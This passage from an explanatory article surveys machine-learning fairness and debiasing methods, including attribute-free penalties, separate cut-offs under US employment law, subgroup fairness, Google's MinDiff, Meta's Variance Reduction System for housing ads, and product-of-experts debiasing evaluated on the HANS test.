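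In an invented example, ten women and ten men apply to a firm that hires everyone with a positive score. Eight of the ten long-haired applicants are women, as are two of the ten short-haired applicants, so w is 0.8 for long hair and 0.2 for short.

| Hair | p | Women | Men | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 0.8 | 2 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Long | 0.4 | 3 | 1 | −0.10 | 0.05 |
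| Long | 0.2 | 3 | 1 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Short | 0.8 | 0 | 4 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Short | 0.6 | 1 | 3 | 0.10 | −0.05 |
| Short | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | −0.30 | −0.45 |

Without the penalty, the firm hires seven men and three women. At λ = 0.5 it hires five of each. The short-haired woman with p = 0.6 loses her place, and the long-haired man with p = 0.4 gains one.

Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, proved a similar result for predicting a quantity such as salary. The most accurate prediction that satisfies demographic parity without using the attribute relies on an estimate of it, and in general also changes the order of people within a group.

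Their proof covered exact parity between two groups. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) extended it to penalties of any strength. One of the paper's penalties pairs people whose features suggest different groups and moves their predictions towards each other. Suppose the groups are equally large, and the model predicts £50,000 for someone who is 80% likely to be a man and £40,000 for someone who is 60% likely to be a woman. If the method pairs these two at λ = 1, the higher prediction falls by about £4,600 and the lower one rises by about £1,500. The prediction changes more for the person whose gender is easier to infer. Generali Lince and colleagues also tested a simpler approach, which guesses the attribute and then corrects the prediction as if the guess were certain, and found that it generally fails to equalise the groups.

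### Tests on real data

Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that few employers would feed hair length into a hiring model, so they also used the records of about 9,000 applicants to a US master's programme in computer science. The programme had admitted men and women at almost equal rates. To create a bias, the researchers changed a quarter of the women's acceptances to rejections in the data.

The other features, such as country and research interests, gave only weak clues to gender. A classifier that predicted gender from them had an AUROC of 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. Even so, among the half of the applicants held out for testing, the penalised model rejected 43 people whom the ordinary model would have admitted. Five were women whose other features resembled those of male applicants, so they lost places because of a penalty meant to help women. The penalty raised women's admission rate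 from 71.4% of men's to 77.6%, the highest ratio the method could reach.

Lipton and colleagues propose using gender openly to set a separate cut-off for each group. This raised the ratio to 78.3% at the same accuracy as the penalised model, and to about 100% after losing less than one further percentage point of accuracy. They repeated the comparison on five public datasets. The table shows the protected group's rate of positive predictions as a percentage of the other group's, with the separate cut-offs chosen to match the penalised model's accuracy.

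| Prediction (protected group) | No penalty | Penalty without the attribute | Separate cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income (women) | 31% | 29% | 53% |
| Response to bank marketing (married people) | 82% | 102% | 100% |
| Credit default (women) | 88% | 85% | 100% |
| Employee departure (married people) | 65% | 69% | 100% |
| Customer departure (married people) | 49% | 84% | 100% |

On the credit data, the penalty also lowered accuracy from 82% to 74%. Part of this poor result comes from the approximation in Zafar and colleagues' method, and another algorithm might do better. But no algorithm that lacks the attribute can beat the best separate cut-offs. Once the hiring rate for each group is fixed, accuracy is highest when the firm picks the most promising people within each group, and a rule without access to gender can at best make the same choices.

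In the invented pool, the firm would hire the top five women and the top five men. It would still hire the short-haired woman, but not the long-haired man with p = 0.4. The firm can expect 6.8 suitable hires, compared with 6.4 under the penalty and 7.2 with no attempt to close the gap. These advantages depend on accurate estimates of p, which are hard to obtain from unrepresentative data.

### The dispute over using gender openly

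With separate cut-offs, two people with the same qualifications can receive different decisions because of their gender. Since 1991, Title VII, the main US law on employment discrimination, has expressly prohibited using different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment-related tests. A hiring model may well count as such a test.

Openly using the attribute has since become harder to defend in the United States. In 2026 the EEOC voted to rescind guidance that had supported race- and sex-conscious decisions to improve opportunities for minorities and women. The agency argued that the guidance conflicted with Title VII, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*.

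Federal pressure to equalise hiring rates has weakened too. HR Dive reported that an executive order of April 2025 directed agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact liability. As of July 2026, the EEOC was also planning to rescind interpretive parts of the guidelines that contain the 80% rule, according to Ogletree. But Taft's *Executive Order 14281* explains that an executive order cannot change Title VII or state law, so employers may still face disparate-impact claims.

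The ethical objection is that separate cut-offs may themselves be discriminatory. They may also compensate for past discrimination, but someone has to decide when that is justified and how large the adjustment should be. Lipton and colleagues don't settle these questions, but argue that policymakers can at least debate a cut-off for each group, whereas the effect of λ on individuals is much harder to follow.

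The case for keeping gender out of the hiring decision is partly legal. Zafar and colleagues regard using it at that stage as disparate treatment and warn that it could lead to reverse discrimination. Employers also may not know an applicant's gender, and a model that doesn't use it gives the same answer to any two applicants whose other recorded features match.

Zafar and colleagues also tested a variant of their method that protects some individuals. They chose people whom the ordinary model had accepted and required the penalised model to accept them too. This variant lost more accuracy in reaching the same ratio between the groups, and its guarantee covers only people in the training data.

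These are good reasons, but the resulting decisions still aren't gender-neutral, because the most accurate rules of this kind work by estimating gender. Lipton and colleagues point out that if the other features reveal gender completely, a model can reproduce any gender-specific rule without receiving gender. In their view, such a model should be no less legally suspect than one that does receive it. Employers would also have a reason to collect features that predict gender but not job performance. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) warns that such incentives may lead these methods to amplify the injustice they were meant to correct.

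### Fair to women and to black applicants, but not to black women

A model with equal rates for each protected attribute can still discriminate against people who share a combination of attributes. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a population with equal numbers of black men, black women, white men and white women, in which a model approves all the black men and white women and nobody else. Its approval rate is 50% for men, women, black people and white people, yet it rejects every black woman and every white man. The paper calls this *fairness gerrymandering*.

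Their remedy is to constrain a large collection of subgroups, defined by simple rules over the protected attributes. For every subgroup g,

(share of the population in g) × (difference between g's approval rate and the overall rate) ≤ γ

In the example, women as a whole score 0.5 × 0 = 0, but black women score 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. Weighting by size keeps chance differences in tiny groups from dominating, but it also gives those groups less protection. A group that makes up 1% of the population could have an approval rate 40 points below average and score only 0.004.

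Training alternates between an Auditor, which searches for the subgroup with the largest violation, and a Learner, which trains a new model with penalties for the subgroups found so far. The final classifier picks at random among the Learner's models. The Auditor's task amounts to predicting the model's decisions from the protected attributes, which can be computationally intractable in the worst case. In practice, Kearns and colleagues use ordinary regression, which may miss a violation.

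These constraints would not have protected the short-haired women in the hiring simulation, because the subgroups are defined by protected attributes and hair length is not one.

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, tested whether gerrymandering arises without anyone intending it. On three of four datasets, constraining one attribute at a time left much more subgroup unfairness than constraining subgroups directly. One task was to predict which of 1,994 US communities had high rates of violent crime, with 18 protected attributes related to race. The researchers compared false positive rates, the share of lower-crime communities that the model wrongly flagged. Subgroup constraints cut the largest violation from 0.026 to below 0.005, while the error rate rose from 12% to 16%. For a subgroup making up a tenth of the data,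 this means the difference in false positive rates fell from 26 percentage points to less than 5. Removing the violation entirely raised the error rate to about 21%, still better than the 30% from labelling every community as lower-crime. All these figures come from the training data, so they don't show how fair the model would be on new cases.

Other methods have the same weakness. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) summarises evidence that models trained with reweighting or adversarial debiasing often meet fairness constraints on single attributes but still treat people with different combinations of attributes unequally.

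*Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) objects that a few survey questions already produce more than a thousand subgroups, with no clear point to stop dividing them. It also warns that so many constraints could leave no feasible solution. But a useless model that gives everyone the same decision always meets the constraints that Kearns and colleagues use, so the practical concern is how much those constraints reduce accuracy.

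Small subgroups are another difficulty. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 combinations, so a dataset of 2,000 people averages about two people per combination. For this reason, *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) rejects treating every combination as a new protected attribute and applying the older methods. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) instead uses a penalty to reduce the dependence between predictions and all the protected attributes jointly. If that dependence were eliminated, predictions would satisfy demographic parity for every attribute and every combination.

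*Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) uses an adversary but compares only sets of subgroups that together contain enough people. It uses one adversary for all the sets, which limits the computation needed. The smallest subgroups are protected only as part of larger sets, so a model could still treat one of them badly if better results for the rest of its set offset the harm.

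## Bias penalties in deployed products: Google's MinDiff and Meta's housing advertisements

The covariance limit in the hiring simulation equalised men's and women's average scores, but groups with equal averages can still receive very different decisions. MinDiff, a penalty developed at Google, compares the full distributions of two groups' scores, and Google has applied it to two large production systems. After a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department, Meta added a system that corrects who sees housing advertisements, rather than retraining the models that rank ads.

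### Matching two groups' scores

*Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching* (Prost, Qian and colleagues, 2019) presents MinDiff, a method designed for classifiers whose positive decisions count against someone, for instance by flagging a comment as abusive. MinDiff aims to equalise false positive rates across groups. In this example, the false positive rate is the share of harmless comments that the classifier wrongly flags. The penalty therefore compares only the scores of examples whose correct label is negative. Training needs group labels for only some of these examples.

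An earlier version penalised the correlation between score and group. Prost and colleagues replaced it with the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD):

total loss = task loss + λ × MMD

MMD = mean k(a, a′) + mean k(b, b′) − 2 × mean k(a, b)

The scores a and a′ come from one group, b and b′ from the other, and each mean covers all possible pairs. The function k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)²/l²) measures how similar two scores are. It equals 1 for identical scores and approaches 0 when they differ by much more than l, which the researchers set to 0.1. MMD adds the average similarity within each group and subtracts twice the average similarity between the groups. If both groups have the same distribution of scores, the result is zero.

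Suppose two harmless comments from group A score 0.3 and 0.7, and two from group B both score 0.5. Both groups average 0.5, so the correlation between group and score is zero, yet a cut-off of 0.6 flags one of A's comments and neither of B's. The average similarity is 0.5 within A, 1 within B and about 0.02 between them. MMD is therefore about 1.46, and a penalty on it pushes the model to change the scores. For more than two groups, *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) matches each group's scores to the overall distribution.

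The unpenalised model predicted high incomes from census records with 84.5% accuracy, but its false positive rates for men and women differed by 12 percentage points. The correlation penalty did not reduce this gap below 2 points, and accuracy fell to about 65% as λ rose. MMD reduced the gap to less than 1 point while accuracy stayed above 83%.

The published results from Google's products are more limited. One product was a classifier whose purpose Prost and colleagues don't disclose, though they give abusive comments as one example of where the method applies. With the correlation penalty, its false positive rate was 5.22 times as high for the protected group as for the majority. With MMD the ratio was 2.82, still a large disparity, and performance on the main task did not suffer. Prost and colleagues report no ratio for the classifier without a penalty, so the total improvement is unknown.

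The other product was a recommender system. The researchers took pairs of items where a user had clicked only one, and measured how often the model had ranked the clicked item higher. This accuracy was lower for one subgroup. The correlation penalty cut the gap by 60%, and MMD cut what remained by 65%, leaving about 14% of the original gap.

### When the gap vanishes only in training

MinDiff became the main training-time fairness method in the Responsible AI toolkit for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. In *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*, Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022) tested whether MinDiff still works in networks large enough to memorise their training data. They used Waterbirds and the celebrity faces, where only 6% of the blond people are men. On the faces, they measured how much the false negative rate, the share of blond people the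 model fails to identify as blond, differed between men and women.

At λ = 1.5, MinDiff reduced this gap from 48.8 to 37.1 points in a small network, while the overall error rate rose from 4.7% to 5.5%. In the largest network, the gap fell only from 42.5 to 41.6 points, which is within the margin of error. On Waterbirds, MinDiff also helped small networks substantially but did not help large ones.

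MinDiff stopped having an effect once the large networks had memorised the training set. After about 20,000 training steps on the face photographs, the error gap between men and women in the training set was zero, so there was nothing left to penalise, although the networks still missed far more blond men than blond women in new photographs. A penalty based on demographic parity would not disappear in this way, because the share of people predicted to be blond can differ between men and women even when every prediction is correct.

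Veldanda and colleagues tried four ways to limit memorisation. Smaller training batches helped only networks near the size at which memorisation begins. Weight decay penalises large weights, and early stopping ends training when the loss on held-out data starts to rise. *Flooding* replaces the task loss L with |L − b| + b, so training raises the loss whenever it falls below a chosen level b. This means some training errors always remain for MinDiff to act on.

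To compare these remedies, the researchers set separate cut-offs for men and women that kept the gap within 10 points, then measured the error rate. The table shows the results for the faces, with λ = 1.5 wherever MinDiff was used.

| Training | Small network | Largest network |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 5.92% | 5.76% |
| MinDiff | 6.36% | 6.07% |
| MinDiff and mild weight decay | 5.82% | 5.08% |
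| MinDiff and early stopping | 6.37% | 4.70% |
| MinDiff and flooding (b = 0.1) | 6.30% | 4.67% |

In the largest network, MinDiff alone did worse than no penalty, and early stopping or flooding gave the best results. The comparison does not include flooding without MinDiff, so flooding alone may account for part of the gain. No single remedy worked best everywhere. On Waterbirds, flooding helped only a little, and early stopping and weight decay worked better.

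Too few group labels can cause the same failure. *FRAPPE* (2023) describes a test of MinDiff on census data in which only 0.1% of the training examples had group labels. The gap in false positive rates soon vanished on the training data but kept growing on the test data. Han and colleagues' adversary had worked with an equally small share of age labels on a hate-speech dataset, so a method's success with few labels in one setting may not carry over to another.

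### How Meta corrects the delivery of housing ads

The U.S. Department of Justice alleged that Meta's algorithms relied partly on characteristics such as race and sex when choosing who would see housing ads. According to the department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Fair Housing Act, and agreed to develop the Variance Reduction System (VRS). "Variance" here means the difference between the people who could have seen an ad and those who did, not statistical variance.

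*Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes Meta's system. Meta does not store its users' race, so VRS estimates it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which uses census statistics to calculate the probability that someone with a given surname and postcode belongs to each racial group. Meta assigns a person to a group when that probability exceeds 50%. To protect privacy, the system processes people in batches, adds random noise to the counts and keeps only totals for each ad. Meta uses the sex that users report.

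The *eligible audience* for an ad consists of everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen any ad on Meta in the past 30 days. A group's eligible ratio is its share of all the ad impressions (single showings of an ad) that this audience received. Its delivery ratio is its share of the impressions of the ad in question. VRS then computes

variance = ½ Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

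If men and women each have an eligible ratio of 0.5, but 40% of an ad's impressions go to men and 60% to women, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. Moving 10% of all impressions from women to men would reduce the variance to zero.

VRS moves impressions by changing bids. Whenever Meta has room to show a user an ad, the candidates compete in an auction on

total bid = advertiser's bid × VRS multiplier + quality bid

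A controller chooses the multiplier for each pair of user and housing ad, using two inputs. The first is which groups the ad is currently under-serving. The second is a numerical summary of the user from a model that learns from ad clicks and does not receive race or sex.

Timmaraju and colleagues trained the controller by reinforcement learning in simulated auctions. After each batch of impressions, the reward was the number shown to under-served groups minus the number shown to over-served groups. If seven of ten impressions went to under-served groups, the reward was 4. The controller received only this noisy total, so a neural network learned to assign each user a value, with the values in a batch adding up to the reward. A high value in effect marks someone as a likely member of an under-served group, so the controller works through proxies, as the hiring model did with hair length.

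Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS) has separate controllers for sex and race, and raises a bid only when both controllers indicate an increase. The more effective of two versions lowers the bid in all other cases. Over two weeks on Meta's platforms, this version reduced the share of ads with a variance above 10% by 76% for sex and 54% for race.

Timmaraju and colleagues classify VRS as post-processing. VRS uses a bias measure to train its controller, but that measure is not part of the loss for the models that predict clicks and rank ads, so those models keep whatever associations they have learned. If Meta removed the controller, those associations would influence delivery again.

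### Official targets and results

Meta launched the system for US housing ads in early 2023, according to Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023). That January, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* announced the compliance targets, which rose in stages until the end of the year. Meta proposed Guidehouse as independent reviewer, and the department agreed. The table combines results from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) and its 2024 report of the same name. It shows the percentage of housing ads with more than 1,000 impressions that were within each variance limit.

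| Limit | Target, early 2023 | Result, Jan–Apr 2023 | Final target | Result, May–Aug 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 82.6 | 89.7 | 91.7 | 95.1 |
| Sex, 5% | 73.2 | 81.6 | 84.5 | 89.0 |
| Race, 10% | 72.2 | 77.2 | 81.0 | 85.5 |
| Race, 5% | 54.3 | 56.7 | 61.0 | 68.8 |

Guidehouse's figures match Meta's exactly, but Guidehouse calculated them from totals that Meta supplied. The match therefore confirms Meta's arithmetic but is little evidence that the totals were right. The privacy noise probably makes the results look worse than they are. On artificial data, Guidehouse found an average variance of 5.0% without noise and 6.7% with it. Measurements of a single ad can also be very unreliable. For one artificial ad, the measured variance ranged from 2.9% to 26.3% over 30 runs on identical data.

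In July 2025, *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) described VRS as operating on every ad that its advertiser labels as housing, employment or credit. Meta had voluntarily extended the system to employment and credit ads. Court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026, and neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have announced whether the system has continued since.

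### Fewer people reached at a higher cost

The compliance targets do not cover how many people see an ad or what the advertiser pays. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) measured both in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. Meta requires advertisers to declare housing ads, which switches VRS on, so the researchers could not run a housing ad without it. Instead they used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. They ran each ad in two versions, one declared as housing and one not. Each version ran for a day on a budget of $20. They ran 36 such pairs, half to test for differences by race and half by sex.

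Without VRS, the variance by race exceeded 10% in all 18 race tests. With VRS, it was below 10% in all of them and below 5% in 15. Variance by sex was mostly small even without VRS. The researchers had to estimate the eligible ratios from the average delivery of the VRS ads, which biases the results in the system's favour. But the number of people in each group whom Meta matched to real accounts gave almost the same ratios, so the improvement is probably real.

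VRS also reduced *reach*, the number of different people who saw an ad, by an average of 9.82% and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.02%. Advertisers generally set a budget and let Meta bid for them, so they pay for the correction without being told about it.

Imana and colleagues also criticise the settlement's terms. Because variance is calculated from impressions, an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced between the sexes. Because every ad counts equally, Meta could meet the 10% target for race while exempting the largest 19% of ads, though this does not show that it has done so. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of impressions.

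Meta's voluntary extension of VRS to employment and credit ads looks weaker. When the researchers declared the hair-product ad as housing, 43–44% of its impressions went to Black users. When they declared it as employment or credit, the share was 55–60%, close to the 60–65% without VRS. This comparison used only one ad, shown to three audiences.

The loss of reach may be avoidable. Imana and colleagues split the $20 budget equally among separate campaigns for Black women, Black men, White women and White men. In the vast majority of tests, this reached more people in every group than VRS did, at a lower cost per person. Housing advertisers could not easily do this themselves, since the settlement bars Meta from letting them target by race or sex, so Meta would have to split the budgets for them.

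### Does VRS level down?

A gap between groups can close because one group gains or because the other loses, and measuring the gap alone does not show which happened. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that many fairness methods therefore level down, sometimes by making every group worse off. They call this "strict egalitarianism by default" and say it defeats the purpose of improving outcomes for disadvantaged groups. In their view, researchers in the field do not do the measurement or analysis needed to justify such losses. They propose judging methods by the harms people suffer.

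For Google's classifier, Prost and colleagues report only the ratios between the groups' false positive rates, so readers cannot tell whether the ratio improved because the protected group's rate fell or because the majority's rose. If the rates were initially 5.2% and 1%, for example, either lowering the first to 2.8% or raising the second to nearly 1.9% would give a ratio of about 2.8.

For Meta, the best evidence comes from the hair-product ad, which Imana and colleagues ran in six pairs, three for race and three for sex. Both groups lost reach in four of the six pairs. In a fifth, one group's reach fell substantially and the other made no matching gain. These results are consistent with levelling down, but they come from one cheap ad that, without VRS, went disproportionately to Black users and women. The two versions also had different audiences, so competition from other advertisers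 may explain some of the differences.

It is still unclear whether VRS levels down access to housing ads. Meta could find out by running real housing ads with and without the system, but the results that Timmaraju and colleagues report from such a test cover only the share of ads above the variance limit. Imana and colleagues suggest requiring VRS to deliver at least as many impressions as an ad would receive without it. But they themselves object to counting impressions, so a requirement to reach at least as many people in each group would protect users better.

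## A weak model that learns the shortcut first: natural language inference

Most of the methods so far require knowing, or at least estimating, which group each person belongs to. Shortcuts in text rarely come with such labels, and designers can't delete them because they consist of words the model has to read. So researchers have trained a second, weaker model to learn the shortcut, then trained the main model to learn what the weaker one misses. Much of this work uses *natural language inference* (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

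### Word overlap and the HANS test

An NLI model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The right label is "entailment" if the premise implies the hypothesis, "contradiction" if it rules the hypothesis out, and "neutral" otherwise. MNLI, a standard dataset, has about 393,000 training pairs. Crowd workers wrote its hypotheses, and a quick way to write a contradiction is to negate the premise, so "not" became a sign of contradiction. He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, trained a classifier that received only the hypothesis. It still labelled 52.5% of MNLI pairs correctly, compared with 35.4% for always choosing the most common label.

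McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, studied a different shortcut, in which a model predicts entailment whenever the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. They found 2,158 training pairs in MNLI that support this rule and only 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could classify those pairs correctly by using a second shortcut based on negation.

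HANS is a test set designed to expose the overlap shortcut. It has 30,000 pairs, generated from 30 templates, in which the hypothesis uses only words from the premise. The hypothesis follows from the premise in only half of them. For example, "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctors. BERT scored about 84% on MNLI but got every HANS pair of this kind wrong. Linguists scored 97% on a sample of HANS, and crowd workers scored 76%. The crowd workers did about equally well on both halves, so the overlap shortcut probably doesn't explain their errors.

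BERT learned to avoid the shortcut and did very well on HANS after McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 similar pairs to its training data. But when they left some templates out of training, it scored 0% on passive sentences that do imply the hypothesis, probably because the remaining passive sentences mostly did not imply theirs. BERT had apparently replaced one shortcut with another, a case of bias substitution.

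### The product of experts

He, Zha and Wang proposed a method that needs no new examples, as did Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*. Training starts with a *bias-only model*, which receives only features that reveal the shortcut. For HANS, Clark and colleagues used a simple linear classifier with five measures of overlap, such as the share of the hypothesis's words that appear in the premise. They then froze this model and trained the main model on a joint prediction:

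joint probability of a label ∝ main model's probability × bias-only model's probability

The symbol ∝ means that the products are rescaled to add up to one. This combination is called a *product of experts*. Training changes only the main model, which is then used alone on new data.

Suppose the main model gives each of two labels a probability of 0.5. If the bias-only model gives the right label 0.9, the joint probability is also 0.9 and the loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. If the bias-only model gives the right label 0.1, the loss is −ln 0.1, or about 2.30. The training signal that pushes the main model's score towards the right label is proportional to one minus the joint probability, so it is nine times as strong in the second case.

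The product also removes the reward for copying the shortcut. Suppose the shortcut is right 90% of the time. A model trained alone can cut its average loss from 0.69 to 0.33 by giving the shortcut's answer a probability of 0.9. In the product, the average loss is already 0.33 when the main model gives that answer a probability of 0.5. If the main model copied the shortcut too, the loss would rise to 0.45, because the joint prediction would be far too confident when the shortcut fails.

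He, Zha and Wang show that this is a penalty in disguise. Apart from a constant,

joint loss = task loss + ln Σ (main model's probability × bias-only model's probability)

where the sum covers all the labels. The second term is large when both models favour the same label, and λ is fixed at 1. If the bias-only model is certain of the right answer, the penalty cancels the task loss and the main model learns nothing from that example.

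They tested this limit on another NLI dataset by adding to each hypothesis a word that named a label. When the word gave the true label in 90% of the training examples, ordinary training lost about 20 points of accuracy and the product lost about 5. When the word gave the true label in every training example, neither method did better than guessing.

### Finding the shortcut without naming it

Building a bias-only model this way requires knowing the shortcut. *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) replaces it with a copy of BERT trained on only 2,000 MNLI pairs. The researchers had seen that when part of the data contained an artificial clue to the label, BERT began by relying on that clue almost completely. They chose the sample size and training time without using HANS. They looked for a model that was right on 60–70% of the training pairs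 it hadn't seen and very confident in more than 90% of its answers.

Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, used all the training data but a smaller model, with 4 million parameters compared with BERT's 110 million. They examined the 1,000 training pairs that it got wrong with high confidence. In 43% of them, it had predicted contradiction and the hypothesis contained a negation; in another 43%, it had predicted entailment and the two sentences shared many words. The small model had learned both known shortcuts without the researchers specifying either.

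*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) notes that training a separate weak model takes extra computation. *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training* (Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by building the bias model from the main model's early layers and training both together.

### Results on HANS and on ordinary data

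The table shows accuracy in per cent. Random guessing would score 50 on each half of HANS.

| Training | MNLI | HANS, hypothesis follows | HANS, hypothesis doesn't follow | HANS overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small weak model alone | 66.9 | 99.8 | 0.4 | 50.1 |
| BERT, ordinary training | 84.5 | 98.1 | 26.7 | 62.4 |
| BERT, product with overlap features (Clark and colleagues) | 83.0 | 64.7 | 71.2 | 67.9 |
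| BERT, product with small weak model (Sanh and colleagues) | 81.4 | 81.1 | 56.4 | 68.8 |
| The same, plus some ordinary loss | 83.3 | 94.5 | 41.4 | 67.9 |

The overall gain is about six points whether or not the researchers named the shortcut. The early-stopped copy of BERT gave a similar result, 68.5% on HANS and 80.7% on MNLI. But these averages combine large changes in opposite directions. With the overlap features, BERT became much better at pairs where overlap misleads and much worse at pairs where it points to the right answer. It was then more accurate on the misleading pairs than on the others, which suggests overcorrection. With the small weak model, accuracy on the misleading pairs more than doubled but was still not far above guessing.

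HANS scores are also noisy. Across six training runs, Sanh and colleagues' scores on the misleading pairs had standard deviations of 6 to 8 points.

Some of the gains may not come from the product. He, Zha and Wang used the premise-blind classifier as the bias-only model, although it cannot detect overlap. On pairs with the same words in a different order, BERT's F1 score for recognising that the hypothesis doesn't follow still rose from 7.8 to 79.8. (F1 combines the share of such pairs a model finds with how often it is right when it flags one.) Their debiased BERT models trained for eight passes through the data and the ordinary ones for four, so longer training may explain part of the difference.

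Deleting every training example that a bias-only model with overlap features got right reduced BERT's MNLI accuracy to 51.7%, compared with 81.7% when BERT was trained in a product with the same bias-only model. Training in a product lowered accuracy more for weaker main models. The accuracy of one that ignores word order fell from 72.2% to 58.8%, presumably because it could learn little beyond what the bias-only model had already captured.

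On other tasks, the method can lower scores on ordinary examples by more. Utama and colleagues trained BERT to recognise duplicate questions, again using an early-stopped copy as the weak model. The main model's F1 score on non-duplicates that share many words rose from 17.6 to 69.4, but its score on ordinary duplicates fell from 87.9 to 77.4.

There is some evidence that debiasing improves accuracy on more datasets when the shortcut isn't specified in advance. Utama and colleagues trained models on MNLI with a related method, which makes the training targets less certain on suspected shortcut examples, and tested them on four other NLI datasets. Targeting only word overlap slightly reduced accuracy on two of the datasets, while using the early-stopped model to identify shortcut examples raised accuracy on all four, by 0.4 to 3.0 points.

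### A main model that reverses the shortcut

The main model can learn to cancel the bias-only model's prediction instead of ignoring the shortcut. Clark and colleagues showed this with an artificial dataset in which a word at the start of the hypothesis usually indicated the label, and a word at the end indicated when the first word was random. The bias-only model received only the first word. The main model learned to subtract the bias-only prediction when the final word marked the first as random. When used without the bias-only model on these examples, the main model gave the label indicated by the random word an average probability of 22.5%, whereas an unbiased model would give 33%.

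To fix this, Clark and colleagues raised the bias-only probability to a power that the main model computes for each example. A power of zero switches the bias-only model off. On the artificial dataset, this increased accuracy from 71.9% to 75.8%. On real data, the main model sometimes set the power near zero for almost every example and went back to using the shortcut, so they added a penalty to discourage that.

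The change mattered most for questions about images, where the bias-only model saw only the type of question, such as "How many". The plain product raised accuracy from 39.2% to 39.9%, the adjustable power to 48.7% and the extra penalty to 52.1%. But the researchers used the test set to choose the strength of that penalty, so the 52.1% is probably too high.

The main model fails more drastically when the weak model is too capable. When Sanh and colleagues increased the weak model's size to 41 million parameters, the main model got 97% of the misleading HANS pairs right but only 3% of the others. Its accuracy on MNLI was 28%, which is worse than guessing among three labels. The larger weak model had solved many examples without the shortcut, so the main model had learned mostly from the examples the weak model got wrong.

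### Learning from another model's errors

Later methods replace the product with weights on the training examples. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, train a biased network and a main network side by side. The biased network's loss multiplies the ordinary training signal by p^q, where p is the probability it gives the right label and q is a setting between 0 and 1. With q = 0.5, an example at p = 0.81 keeps 90% of its signal and one at p = 0.01 keeps only 10%. The biased network therefore concentrates on what it already finds easy. The main network weights each example by

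biased network's loss / (biased network's loss + main network's loss)

If the main network gives the right label a probability of 0.5, as in the earlier example, its loss is 0.69. The weight is then about 0.77 if the biased network gives that label a probability of 0.1, and about 0.13 if the biased network gives it 0.9.

Nam and colleagues tested the method on pictures of digits whose colour matched the digit in 99.5% of the training images. On images where colour did not predict the digit, accuracy rose from 35.3% to 63.4%. Group DRO, which used colour labels, reached 59.7%.

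*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) presents a simpler method, JTT. It trains an ordinary model briefly, then trains a second model on data in which the training examples the first one got wrong appear many times. On MNLI, with groups based on the label and on whether the hypothesis contains a negation, JTT raised worst-group accuracy from 67.9% to 72.6%, compared with 70.2% for Learning from Failure and 77.7% for group DRO. JTT also reduced average accuracy from 82.4% to 78.6%, a larger loss than with either of the others.

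### Is the easy feature always the bias?

All these methods assume that a model learns the shortcut before it learns the task. Nam and colleagues offer evidence that this holds whenever the shortcut does harm. When colour predicted the digit in the training data, a network trained to recognise digits scored only 50.3% on balanced images, but one trained to recognise colours on the same data scored almost 100%. Colour is easier to learn than shape, so only colour became a shortcut. *Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification* (2022) found the same asymmetry in X-rays. A network trained to detect pneumonia quickly learned the X-ray's source instead, but one trained to identify the source showed almost no sign of using pneumonia.

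Even if harmful shortcuts are easy to learn, not every hard example is an exception to a shortcut. Networks also learn mislabelled examples late, as Nam and colleagues acknowledge. They train their biased network with a loss that other researchers designed to keep models from fitting wrong labels too quickly. If a weak model gives the true label a probability of 0.9 but the recorded label is wrong, the product of experts produces the same loss of 2.30 as when a shortcut misleads. This pushes the main model strongly towards the wrong answer. JTT repeats the mislabelled example many times in the training data.

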